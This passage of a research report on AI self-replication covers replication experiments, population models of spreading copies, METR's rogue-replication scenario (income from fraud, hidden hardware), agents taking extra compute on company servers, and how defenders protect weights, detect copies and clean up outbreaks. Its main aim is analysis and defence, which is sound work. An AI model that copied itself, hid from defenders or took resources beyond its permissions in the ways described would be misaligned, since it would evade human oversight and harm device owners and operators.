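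Forgetting could also make a copy more dangerous. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training. An update meant to add knowledge could therefore weaken the model's refusals. In a test included in the survey by Hou and colleagues, training on new tasks eroded safety behaviour. Irregular also showed that an agent's changes to its own model could remove a learned refusal. A copy that trained itself without supervision might accidentally lose its safeguards or a skill it needed to install further copies.

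A newer method avoids training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model looked for the cause of its mistakes, chose new values for some of the weights, and could test the changes on practice problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, after a few hours on one graphics chip.

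This is impressive, but it isn't a way of learning from the internet, because the code the model ran had no network access. The best edit mainly helped with an existing fault, in which the model ran out of room before finishing an answer. The unedited model once repeated the same sentence 549 times. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Smaller models did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

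### What can go wrong with what a copy reads

Web pages can be wrong, and some contain text written to mislead or take over an agent. If a copy has no operator, nobody is there to notice when it believes a false page. If it saves the mistake in its notes, the mistake stays there even after the page is corrected. If the copy trains on the page, the mistake is even harder to undo. Anyone who finds a bad document can delete it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that researchers have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

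A small model may also make poor use of a good page. Guan and colleagues explain that models small enough for one graphics chip can take in less text at once and are worse at finding something they read much earlier, so a fact may drop out of the context before the model can use it. Their worm also had trouble with complicated websites and wasted steps on web addresses it had made up.

Even writing notes takes a long time on slow hardware. At 23 tokens a minute, the speed Anthropic's television boxes reached, a 500-word note would take almost half an hour.

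A copy that loses its internet connection still has its weights and any notes on its own disk, so it can keep working on whatever is stored there. But it can't check whether its information is still true, and if it relies on a model on someone else's server, it stops working at once.

### Knowledge and access

A running copy can learn from the internet how to get into other systems, but that knowledge only works on systems that are still vulnerable. The Toronto worm could use what it read because the flaws were still there. The same information would have been useless against machines with the updates installed.

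Reading does little to remove many of the other obstacles to replication. A model that has read what a cloud company's identity check requires still needs the identity document, and one that knows the price of a server still needs the money to rent it. A web page gives access directly only in unusual cases, such as when somebody has published a working password by mistake.

The internet connection itself can matter more than anything the copy reads. A copy that could download pages but couldn't send anything to other machines would stay up to date without being able to spread.

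## How many copies could survive, and what decides whether they die out?

If an AI system can copy itself, the number of copies running a few months later depends on how often each one makes another and how long it lasts before somebody removes it. A copy can't start until its weights arrive, so file size limits how fast the population can grow.

### Sending the weights and running them

A model with 27 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 billion bits. Sending it over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second takes 72 minutes. The largest models would take days at that speed. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion weights.

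| Model | Size | Time to send at 100 Mbit/s | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 4 bits each | 0.77 GB | 1 minute | 1 |
| 27 billion weights, 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 1 |
| 27 billion weights, 16 bits each | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 1 |
| 5 trillion weights, 8 bits each | 5,000 GB | 4.6 days | 63 |

The top row is the Gemma 3 file that Saxton put on a home computer. Home connections usually send data more slowly than they receive it, so copying between homes would often take longer than the table shows. Copying even the 5-trillion-weight model between data centres would take only 67 minutes at 10 billion bits a second.

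Finding somewhere to run that model would be harder. Its weights alone fill 63 chips, so it needs about eight servers with eight chips each. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them costs about $4,600 a day, compared with $72 for the single chip that the 27-billion-weight model needs. While the model runs, the servers need to exchange only intermediate results, not the weights. At 32 kilobytes per token, a connection of one gigabyte a second can carry the results for about 30,000 tokens a second. A large model can therefore run on several ordinary servers, but only if someone pays for them or their owner doesn't notice that they are in use.

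Cheap devices avoid that cost but are very slow. Anthropic's 15 television boxes wrote 0.39 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Saxton's much smaller model would write them in 77 seconds. It read about 37 tokens a second, so it would need almost a minute to read a 2,000-token web page.

Slow hardware also limits what a large population could do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives the example of Kimwolf, a *botnet* (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. According to Anthropic's researchers, a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Split into groups of 15, as in Anthropic's demonstration, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of a model, but a company could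 do the same amount of computing with five servers.

### When a population grows

Biologists use the *birth-death model* to work out whether a small population will grow or die out, and it applies to copies of a program too. Suppose each copy makes an average of b new copies a day, and people remove each copy at an average rate of d a day, so the average copy lasts 1/d days. The expected population after t days is the starting number multiplied by e^((b − d)t). It grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller.

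Even a population that tends to grow can die out while it is small, because someone may happen to remove the only copy before it makes another. The chance of this follows from a short argument:

1. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear.
2. The next event in the copy's life is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the making of a new copy, with probability b/(b + d).
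3. If someone removes it, the line has ended. If it makes a copy, there are now two lines, and both end with probability q².
4. Therefore q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d). This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b.
5. If b is larger than d, the right solution is d/b. Otherwise it is 1, and the line is certain to end.

A population of n copies dies out only if all n lines do. If their fates are independent, the probability is (d/b)^n.

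Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator's population on household devices to double in a matter of days. Suppose it would double every three days if nobody removed any copies. A population growing at rate b doubles in 0.693/b days (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), so b is 0.231 a day. The table shows what happens for different average lifetimes of a copy.

| Average life of a copy | New copies made in that time | Population | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Chance that ten copies' lines all die out |
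|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.9 | Doubles every 3.5 days | 0.14 | Below one in 100 million |
| 10 days | 2.3 | Doubles every 5.3 days | 0.43 | About 0.0002 |
| 5 days | 1.2 | Doubles every 22 days | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 4 days | 0.9 | Halves every 37 days | 1 | 1 |

The second column is like the number of people one patient infects in an epidemic. The population keeps growing only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average, which in this example means lasting more than 4.3 days. Near that point, a small change in how quickly people find copies determines whether the population grows or dies out.

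According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026), researchers expect self-copying AI to make cyberattacks far harder to stop, since switching off one machine leaves copies on other machines untouched. In the model, when copies last ten days on average, the chance of extinction falls from 43% with one copy to 19% with two and 8% with three. Defenders therefore have a much better chance of eliminating every copy in the first week than in the second month.

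A shrinking population can also take months to die out. If defenders faced 1,000 copies with an average life of four days, they would have to wait about eight months for a 50% chance that all of them were gone. If they stopped removing copies after six months because the numbers were falling, the population might start growing again.

### How fast do copies multiply?

The published experiments allow only rough estimates of b. In Palisade's unassisted chain, each new copy took about 54 minutes. If every copy had kept finding targets like those in the experiment and copying itself at that speed, the population would have doubled about once an hour. The researchers had supplied only three targets, so this growth could not have continued for long.

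The Toronto worm is a better guide because it had to search a network. Guan and colleagues found that it took about five days to reach half of the 33 hosts. Going from one host to 16 takes four doublings, so the population doubled about every 30 hours, and b was about 0.55 a day. On this estimate, the population would have grown only if copies lasted more than 1.8 days on average.

An agent can fail often and still multiply. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) puts the Toronto worm's success rate for a full attack at about 37%. A copy that made one such attempt a day would produce a new copy every 2.7 days on average, and if failures had no consequences, the population would double in less than two days. Failures matter more when they alert someone. If a fifth of the failed attempts led the owner of the attacking machine to remove the copy, d would be 0.63 × 0.2, or about 0.13 a day, still well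 below the 0.37 new copies each copy makes a day. If defenders had no other way of finding copies, about 59% of failed attempts would have to end in removal before the population started to shrink.

### When suitable machines run out

The population can't double forever, because copies use up the machines that can run them. As fewer machines remain free, each copy takes longer to find one and so replicates more slowly. A simple version of the model accounts for this by multiplying b by the share of suitable machines that are still free. If there are K suitable machines, the population levels off at K × (1 − d/b) copies, where new copies only just replace the ones people remove.

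With 10,000 machines, a doubling time of three days if no copies were removed, and an average life of ten days per copy, the population levels off at about 5,700. Starting from one copy, it would typically take about two months to reach half that number, if it didn't die out first. Once the population levelled off, people would remove roughly 570 copies every day, but its size would stay the same because copies would spread back to the cleaned machines. Conficker persisted in a similar way in companies whose machines kept getting reinfected from USB drives.

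If people repair the flaw when they clean a machine, the number of suitable machines falls. In this example, the population would begin to die out once owners had permanently repaired 57% of the machines, even if the rest were never repaired. This assumes that the copies search at random and spend as much time on a repaired machine as on a vulnerable one.

Agents that spread as instructions and notes might reach the limit sooner. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators* expects such agents to reproduce so easily that they would immediately fill any suitable niche and all the neighbouring ones. The files are small enough for this to be plausible, but each agent also needs a model to run it. If that model belongs to a company, the company decides how many agents can use it.

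### When defenders remove many copies at once

The formula for extinction assumes that people remove copies one at a time and that what happens to one doesn't affect the others. This is the model's worst assumption, because exact copies have the same weaknesses. A software update that fixes the flaw they all use can stop them all from spreading, and one company may be able to cut off thousands of customers' devices.

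Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that some measure will remove every copy. The chance that this happens within a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%, whether there are ten copies or ten thousand. The tiny extinction probabilities in the table are therefore far too low for any population whose copies share a weakness.

But a measure that misses even a few copies may achieve much less than it seems to. If defenders removed 99% of 10,000 copies, the remaining 100, doubling every 5.3 days as before, would grow back to 10,000 in about 35 days. The remaining copies would probably be the hardest to remove, perhaps because they run on devices whose owners never install updates or don't know the device is on the network. Copies on neglected machines can keep a population going even when the average copy doesn't last long.

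Both rates can also change as each side responds to the other. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Kimwolf's human operators were trying to build a control network that security companies and network operators could not easily take down. An autonomous agent might adapt too, but so will defenders, so a rate measured in the first week of an outbreak may be useless by the fourth.

In the model, the population also ends for good once no copies are running, but a language model can be restarted from a stored file. Even after defenders cleaned every infected machine, anyone with the weights and the harness could restart the population. If the worm used an open-weight model, the weights would probably still be available for download, so the defenders' success would depend mainly on the harness and the flaws it exploited.

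### METR's argument for a much larger population

All these calculations concern copies that run on other people's devices without paying. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published in November 2024, considers agents that earn money and use it to get good hardware. It starts from agents that are already running outside anyone's control, for example because someone stole or published a capable model's weights. The argument then goes as follows:

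1. **Income.** The agents make money from crime. METR's example is business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as an executive or a supplier and tricks a company into sending a payment. With 5% of this market, the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
2. **Hardware.** They spend the money on chips. An AI agent has no legal identity, which makes buying or renting them harder, but METR thinks that basic identity checks probably wouldn't stop a capable agent. The agents might also buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power available for inference.
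3. **Shutdown.** They spread their hardware over many separate sites, so that closing one does little damage. METR spoke to experts and concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of the sites hidden.
4. **Scale.** They reinvest their income, and the population grows until it can do as much work as thousands or even millions of people.

METR found no decisive barrier to this, but that doesn't mean it is likely. Every step has to work, and an agent that is good at fraud may be bad at running a hidden data centre.

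Income matters so much because it could buy far more computing power than a botnet would provide. By a rough calculation, $200 million a year would rent about 7,600 data-centre chips around the clock at $3 per chip per hour. Those chips would have 190 times the computing power that Anthropic's researchers attribute to a botnet of two million devices. A population that rents its chips could also run far more capable models, because the chips would be close together and have plenty of memory.

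The hardware step is probably the weakest. Thousands of chips leave invoices, delivery records and electricity bills, which should make them easier to trace than the online fraud that governments have struggled for years to stop. At 700 watts each, 7,600 chips use more than 5 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. A determined buyer could still find sellers who ask few questions, particularly for consumer cards, and divide the purchases among many small sites. But as the population grew, the sites would need more suppliers and more people to install and repair equipment, and any of these could expose it. The birth-death model's death rate, d, would therefore rise with the size of the population, so a small hidden group might survive where a large one would not.

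Clymer, Wijk and Barnes disagreed about how important the threat was, and METR gave it lower priority than other risks. There are good reasons for that ranking. Even 7,600 chips would be few compared with the legitimate AI industry, where a single large data centre can hold more than 100,000. A rogue population would have trouble training better models of its own, while its opponents could use the latest ones. Criminals could also misuse a stolen model without waiting for it to escape their control. And a rogue population could stay in business illegally without being able to defeat governments.

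A population that governments couldn't fully shut down might still make other problems worse. If countries agreed to slow AI development, for example, they would have to enforce the agreement on agents that weren't part of it. A government that could do this could probably also restrict the agents' supply of chips, but it might find companies much easier to police than hundreds of hidden sites.

### Traffic, criminals and weak models

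Security experts have raised several practical objections to the idea of large populations, and some are stronger against one kind of population than another.

Network traffic is a problem for copies on household devices. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's researchers note that a spreading model would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. A copy of a 54-gigabyte model that reproduced at the rate in the example would send 12.5 gigabytes a day on average, about as much data as four hours of high-definition video. It would be strange for a television box to send that much, even though it is an ordinary amount to receive. Zhou and Freeman point out that copies could download a published model from a public site instead of sending the weights. The site's owner would see those requests, however, and could refuse them. Traffic is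 much less of a problem for a paying population in data centres.

The most capable models need too much hardware to run on household devices. A model that needs 63 data-centre chips can't run on a smart oven, for example, and the experts in Live Science mention hardware demand as an obstacle for large models in general. A small model can run in many more places, but it is more likely to make a mistake that stops it from spreading or gets it caught.

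Human criminals would be both competitors and allies. Agents that tried to take 5% of the fraud market would compete with people who already have stolen accounts and ways of moving money. Botnets such as Kimwolf have already taken over many of the weakest devices, and their operators have a reason to keep others out. But a criminal might also launch an AI worm, repair it when it failed and pay its bills. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that better security has made major worm attacks much harder and that states have carried out the recent ones, but it predicts that many others would launch such attacks if AI made them easier. A worm released by a criminal might also keep running after the criminal lost interest or went to prison.

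The remaining objection is that the models or the tests aren't good enough. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the AI to do worse in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. That would lower b, because fewer attacks would succeed, and raise d, because someone would notice the ones that did. This is a good reason not to apply laboratory rates to well-run companies. But a worm doesn't need to enter those companies if enough devices elsewhere are badly protected, and Kimwolf infected two million such devices.

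A small model's unreliability is easier to overcome. A single success can make up for several failures if nobody reacts to them. Both the Toronto harness and the notes in Anthropic's experiments helped small models succeed more often. But a mistake like the one Saxton's model made with the garage light could draw an owner's attention long before the copy reproduced.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

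When METR published its argument in 2024, the best public evidence on replication still came from agents that failed all but the easiest tasks, so it was reasonable to doubt that a model would ever install a working copy of itself on a machine nobody had prepared for it. Palisade's chain in May 2026 removed much of that doubt for weakly protected machines with data-centre chips. The Toronto worm then used a model that many people could run, and its population grew for a week on a varied network.

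Anthropic's October experiments made it easier to imagine a population of AI copies that runs on household devices and needs no income or rented computers. They also gave reasons to expect this population to spread slowly and be fairly weak. According to Stanciuc, each copy would take a day or more to make. Such a population now looks easier to start than the one in METR's scenario, but the result looks smaller, at least until models that fit on cheap devices become much more capable.

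Readers of these results disagree about the long run. Clark expects the internet to become more like an ecology, in which some agents find niches and live off other people's infrastructure, and suggests that people may have to release defensive agents against them. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay". Even a few thousand copies that keep coming back after people remove them would be enough for either prediction.

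METR's 2026 study of AI companies adds another group, agents running without permission on a developer's own servers, which would have excellent hardware from the start. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent might take extra computing power there because companies reward models for pursuing their assigned problems very aggressively, and more computing power can help with almost any problem. But the people who run those servers are also the people best able to remove such agents.

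The experiments are much better evidence of how fast copies can multiply than of how long they would last. Palisade, the Toronto team and Anthropic all used isolated or specially built targets, with no defenders looking for the copies, so d was close to zero. Conficker stayed on some computers for years, but it was a small program that most owners never noticed. A language model that filled a television box's memory and kept its processor busy all day would probably make the picture stutter, and the owner might unplug the box without knowing what caused the problem.

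## How can copies be prevented, found and removed?

Defenders can make AI programs harder to copy, search for running copies, and remove the ones they find. For a closed model, the first step is to keep the weights from being copied elsewhere.

### Protecting the weights

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 new security controls to stop people from stealing model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the main ones. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's set of safeguards for models that might significantly help someone make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but could not rule it out.

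One unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It works because the weights are far larger than a model's answers. At about four bytes per token, a service that generates a million tokens a second sends out only 4 megabytes a second. Copying out a 1,000-gigabyte weight file (an illustrative size) at that speed would take almost three days and double the outgoing traffic throughout. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until even an attacker who already controlled many of its systems would find it very hard to take the weights unnoticed.

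Such a limit protects small files much less. At 4 megabytes a second, copying out a 13.5-gigabyte compressed model would take under an hour, and copying out an agent's notes and instructions would take almost no time.

Anthropic also controls who can reach the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. A stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Short-lived permissions and passwords also help against copies in general, because a password that an agent saved in its notes last week will no longer work. They help less when a copy still controls a machine that receives the new passwords automatically.

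Anthropic did not design the ASL-3 safeguards to stop government hackers who target the company specifically, or insiders who have access to the systems that handle weights or can request it. Its list of attackers includes only people and organisations, but an AI agent working inside the company could be in much the same position as one of those insiders. METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, which makes this a serious gap in the 2025 standard. Such agents might use the weights on the company's own servers, where a limit on outgoing data would not affect them.

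### Protecting everyone else's machines

Nobody can stop the weights of an open-weight model from spreading, so prevention depends on the owners of the computers where copies might run. AI companies can do little to help them. Guan and colleagues point out that refusals and usage limits on commercial services have no effect on a worm that runs its own model.

Installing updates fixes flaws that have a patch, but not weak passwords or poor settings, which an adaptable worm like the Toronto one can try to exploit instead. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. They also recommend separating networks, so that a program on one machine can't freely contact all the others.

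Separating groups of agents can stop an outbreak even if it doesn't stop every infection. Suppose a harmful text spreads between a company's email assistants and its coding agents. Each infected agent passes it to an average of 0.6 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other kind. That makes 1.1 new infections per infected agent, so the outbreak grows. If the company blocks messages between the groups, the average falls to 0.6, and the outbreak dies out because each infected agent infects fewer than one other.

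*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a more detailed example of this kind, also with invented numbers. Isolating the agents from outside systems and restricting what they can store reduces the average number of new infections per infected agent from 1.092 to 0.381. At that rate, 1,000 infected agents would be expected to lead to fewer than one new infection in the eighth generation. A real company would have to leave some connections open because its agents need them for their work. A copy may also spread without a network connection, as Conficker did on USB drives.

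### Signs of a running copy

Conficker's creators made it hard to notice by limiting its use of processing power and bandwidth, according to the Rendon Group. A language model can't run on so little. In a data centre, the operator can compare each graphics chip's activity with the scheduled jobs and investigate any chip that is busy without a scheduled job. Another warning sign is the transfer of a model-sized file to an unfamiliar destination, although engineers also move such files for legitimate reasons.

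Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, where software checks them for unusual activity. It also runs *honeypots*, decoy systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. An attempt to log in to one is much stronger evidence of an intruder than heavy traffic on a busy server.

A copy on a rented server is harder to recognise, because renting a server to run a model is common. The cloud company can check who opened the account, who pays for it, and whether its use suddenly changes. The models tested in RepliBench had trouble with some identity checks, but METR doubted that basic checks would stop a capable agent. An account using a stolen identity might also look normal until the victim complained.

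A single hosting company may see too little of an attack to recognise a larger pattern. Officials investigating Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented out to one another, found more than 45 compromised internet addresses at more than 20 US hosting companies, or about two per company, My TechDecisions reports. Companies that compare their findings may see that several small incidents are connected.

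Members of the Conficker Working Group, the coalition that fought the Conficker worm, recommended that such coalitions keep shared data with a trusted neutral party and agree early on who can use it and who gets credit for the work. Some members had suspected others of seeking publicity for everyone's work.

Copies on household devices are harder to detect because most homes have nobody who reads logs or knows how much data a television box normally sends. Slow copying also spreads out the traffic. A 13.5-gigabyte model that copied itself once every ten days would send an average of only 1.35 gigabytes a day. An internet provider might still notice, but it would have to pick that device out of millions. However, slow copying gives defenders more time before there are many copies.

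Simple tests can help owners check their own machines. In April 2009 a member of the Conficker Working Group made a web page, called an eye chart, that showed images from security companies' websites. Conficker blocked those sites, so missing images suggested an infection. Two large South Korean websites used a version of the chart so that visitors could find the worm and remove it themselves. An AI worm would need a different test, but it could be just as simple if every copy interfered with the device in the same recognisable way.

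### Three clean-ups

No public case yet shows how well people could remove a large population of AI copies. The closest precedents are operations against ordinary malicious software.

| | Conficker, from 2009 | Emotet, 2021 | PlugX, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Volunteers from companies, universities and internet registries | Police and prosecutors from eight countries | French police, the security company Sekoia, the FBI and other national authorities |
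| Legal authority | None of its own; it relied on voluntary cooperation | Criminal investigations | Nine court warrants in the US; national authorities decided elsewhere |
| Machines cleaned | No reliable total | No total in the announcement | About 4,258 computers and networks in the US |
| What remained | Millions of infected computers | Other malicious software installed through Emotet | Infected USB drives and machines that the deletion command did not reach |

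Every day, Conficker generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new orders from its creators. Researchers worked out how it generated the list, and the group registered or blocked the addresses before the creators could use them. An earlier attempt against a network called Srizbi had failed after about two weeks because the company FireEye couldn't afford to keep registering addresses.

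Conficker's creators responded with a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, in more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to get those countries' registries to help, and largely succeeded. But two addresses were left unblocked in March 2009, and the creators moved nearly a million computers to the new version. Those computers could pass updates directly to one another, so blocking addresses no longer isolated them. In April the creators used these direct connections to install fake antivirus software.

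Cutting off a worm's orders did not clean the infected computers. In December 2009, the group was still successfully blocking the older versions, but the number of internet addresses with them had levelled off at about 6 million. The new version was harder to cut off, yet it had fallen from over a million addresses to between 300,000 and 400,000.

The police had more control over Emotet. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, describes in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) how the police took over its several hundred servers from the inside. They put their own file on the servers, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The file stopped the criminals from contacting those computers.

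Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers over nine and a half months, more than 45,000 of them in the United States, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. Some were still infected after the takeover because Emotet's operators had sold access to other criminals, and the police file did not remove whatever those criminals had installed. Emotet itself returned in November 2021, after criminals had built new servers.

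PlugX, malware that Chinese state-backed hackers used for spying, came with a command that made it delete itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia took over a PlugX control server in 2023 and found two ways to clean infected machines. Sekoia could send the deletion command, or run more complicated code that would also clean any USB drive plugged into the machine.

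Sekoia could have sent the command to machines all over the world, but Security Affairs reports that Sekoia left the decision to national authorities because of the legal difficulties. According to The Record, an authority that wanted to take part told Sekoia which networks it could clean and received access for three months.

In the United States, the FBI first checked that the command didn't disrupt the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. The Justice Department then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the operation ended on 3 January 2025. Most owners had not known about the infection, so the FBI arranged for their internet providers to tell them.

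The American total is hard to compare with the size of the whole outbreak. SecurityWeek reports that Sekoia saw just over 100,000 internet addresses contacting its server in early April 2024, while Security Affairs gives a cumulative count of about 2.5 million infections. Sekoia could only count addresses because PlugX gives its victims no unique identifiers, and one computer may use many addresses over time.

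### Removing copies that have no central server

The Emotet and PlugX operations depended on infected machines contacting a server that the defenders could take over. Copies of an AI worm might not need such a server, as the Toronto worm showed. A deletion command would help only if the worm's maker had included one and the copies still accepted it. Shoch and Hupp built an emergency stop into their Xerox worm, but a criminal would have little reason to do the same.

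Defenders can look for something the copies share, such as a company's model or a public site that supplies their weights. If copies on weak devices send their queries to an infected computer with a good graphics chip, cleaning that computer first may disable several copies at once. Defenders could also locate some of the copies from their requests to a shared model or site, if the companies keep records and share them.

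The legal groundwork for earlier malware clean-ups would also help in removing AI copies. Courts have allowed the US government to act on privately owned devices before the owners know about the problem. In January 2024, for example, the Justice Department carried out a court-authorised operation against a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers controlled by Russian military intelligence. But the American part of the PlugX clean-up took about five months. An AI population doubling every five days could fill most of the suitable machines in that time, so governments would need to agree on procedures before an outbreak.

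Cleaning an infected agent also takes more than deleting a program, because harmful instructions can remain in its memory or add-ons even after the operator changes the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that deleting the email that brought them in doesn't remove them either. The operator therefore needs clean backups that the agent had no permission to change, and has to check its memory as well as its software before restarting it.

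### Last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It examines three measures that one country might conceivably take alone and at short notice, but none looks reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would create a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Many computers might still survive. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the strength of the pulse inside to a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulses could also wreck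 the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt banking, emergency services, industry and other essential systems. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Stop the routing of traffic.** The companies that run the internet's main networks would have to withdraw the routes between them. Many are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
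- **Stop the system that looks up website names.** Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. Other servers keep temporary copies of the records, so most look-ups would fail only after about a day, and software that already has a numerical address doesn't need to look up the name.
- **Disconnect cables and exchange points.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,500 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private connections.

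A partial shutdown would hinder copying weights much more than sending notes or short messages. Over a connection reduced to one million bits a second, a 54-gigabyte model would take five days to send. Existing copies would also keep running on their own machines. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown could contain an AI but not remove it, and that people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

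The third measure is to release other software against the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find copies and delete them, as Reaper did with Creeper. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it had broken into. Vermeer considers this the most promising of the three measures, but also highly speculative. To beat an adaptable opponent, the hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

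Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre, but expects them to work better when defenders know where the copies are. That would apply to the populations that the 2026 experiments make plausible. Shutting down the internet to remove a few thousand slow copies from television boxes would do far more harm than the copies would.

A government would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that they needed to identify the source to decide how to work with other countries. A government that mistook an AI worm for a foreign attack might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

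### When is an outbreak over?

Failing to find a copy doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose defenders check n randomly chosen devices and find no copies. If a share p of all devices had one, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. Defenders can then be fairly confident that the true share is below 3/n. If 10,000 devices are clean, for example, the share is probably below 0.03%. Among two million devices, that could still mean as many as 600 with copies.

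The calculation also assumes that the test never misses a copy and that neglected devices are as likely to be checked as others. But the owners who agree to a check are probably the ones who install updates.

A long period without attacks on honeypots is good evidence that few active copies remain, provided the honeypots would still attract them. Suppose each remaining copy has a 5% chance per day of attacking a honeypot. With ten copies left, the chance of detecting at least one within a week would be 97%. A single copy would have about a 5% chance of going unnoticed for 60 days, and about a 1% chance of going unnoticed for 90.

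Health authorities use a similar rule for Ebola. They normally wait 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest usual time between infection and symptoms. A computer program has no such limit on how long it can stay inactive. A copy on an unplugged television box could start again when somebody plugs the box in a year later, and a saved file might last much longer.

It would be reasonable to call an outbreak over when it has stopped spreading and is unlikely to restart, even if a few inactive copies might remain. By then, honeypots that caught earlier copies should have caught nothing new for several times the longest known gap between one infection and the next. Random checks, including on old and neglected devices, should have found no copies. Owners should have repaired enough machines that a leftover copy would produce fewer than one new copy on average, and operators should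 have checked their backups and their agents' notes.

The Conficker Working Group never agreed on a test like this. It began without defining success, and within months the registries were asking how long they had to keep blocking domain names. Some registries later said they would stop blocking them for the newest version of Conficker, although hundreds of thousands of internet addresses still showed signs of infection with it.

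## Which laws and company commitments cover self-replication?

Since March 2024, scientists have been asking governments to ban AI systems from copying themselves, but no major AI power has done so. Some laws require developers of the largest models to manage serious risks, which can include self-replication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own safety rules. All three companies once listed self-replication among the dangers that called for special safeguards, but no longer do.

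### The proposed red line

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together scientists from China and the West. The first of the statement's five red lines rules out any AI that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent that trained its own successor would also break it. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, the 24 signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

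The statement is not binding. It proposes that governments enforce the red lines by registering models and training runs above a certain size, and by making access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules meet an international standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their models won't cross a red line.

Read literally, the rule forbids an ability, so a model that could copy itself unaided would break it even if it never made a copy. That makes the rule hard to apply, because much of what copying involves is ordinary computer administration, which developers want their models to do well. The Fudan researchers called their December 2024 paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They had told their agents to replicate, which could count as human approval, but approval in one experiment hardly matters if the rule is about what a model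 is able to do.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 signatories, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. One of its examples was a ban on systems that can replicate without human authorisation. Governments have less than a month left to meet that deadline, and the main new proposal is for next year.

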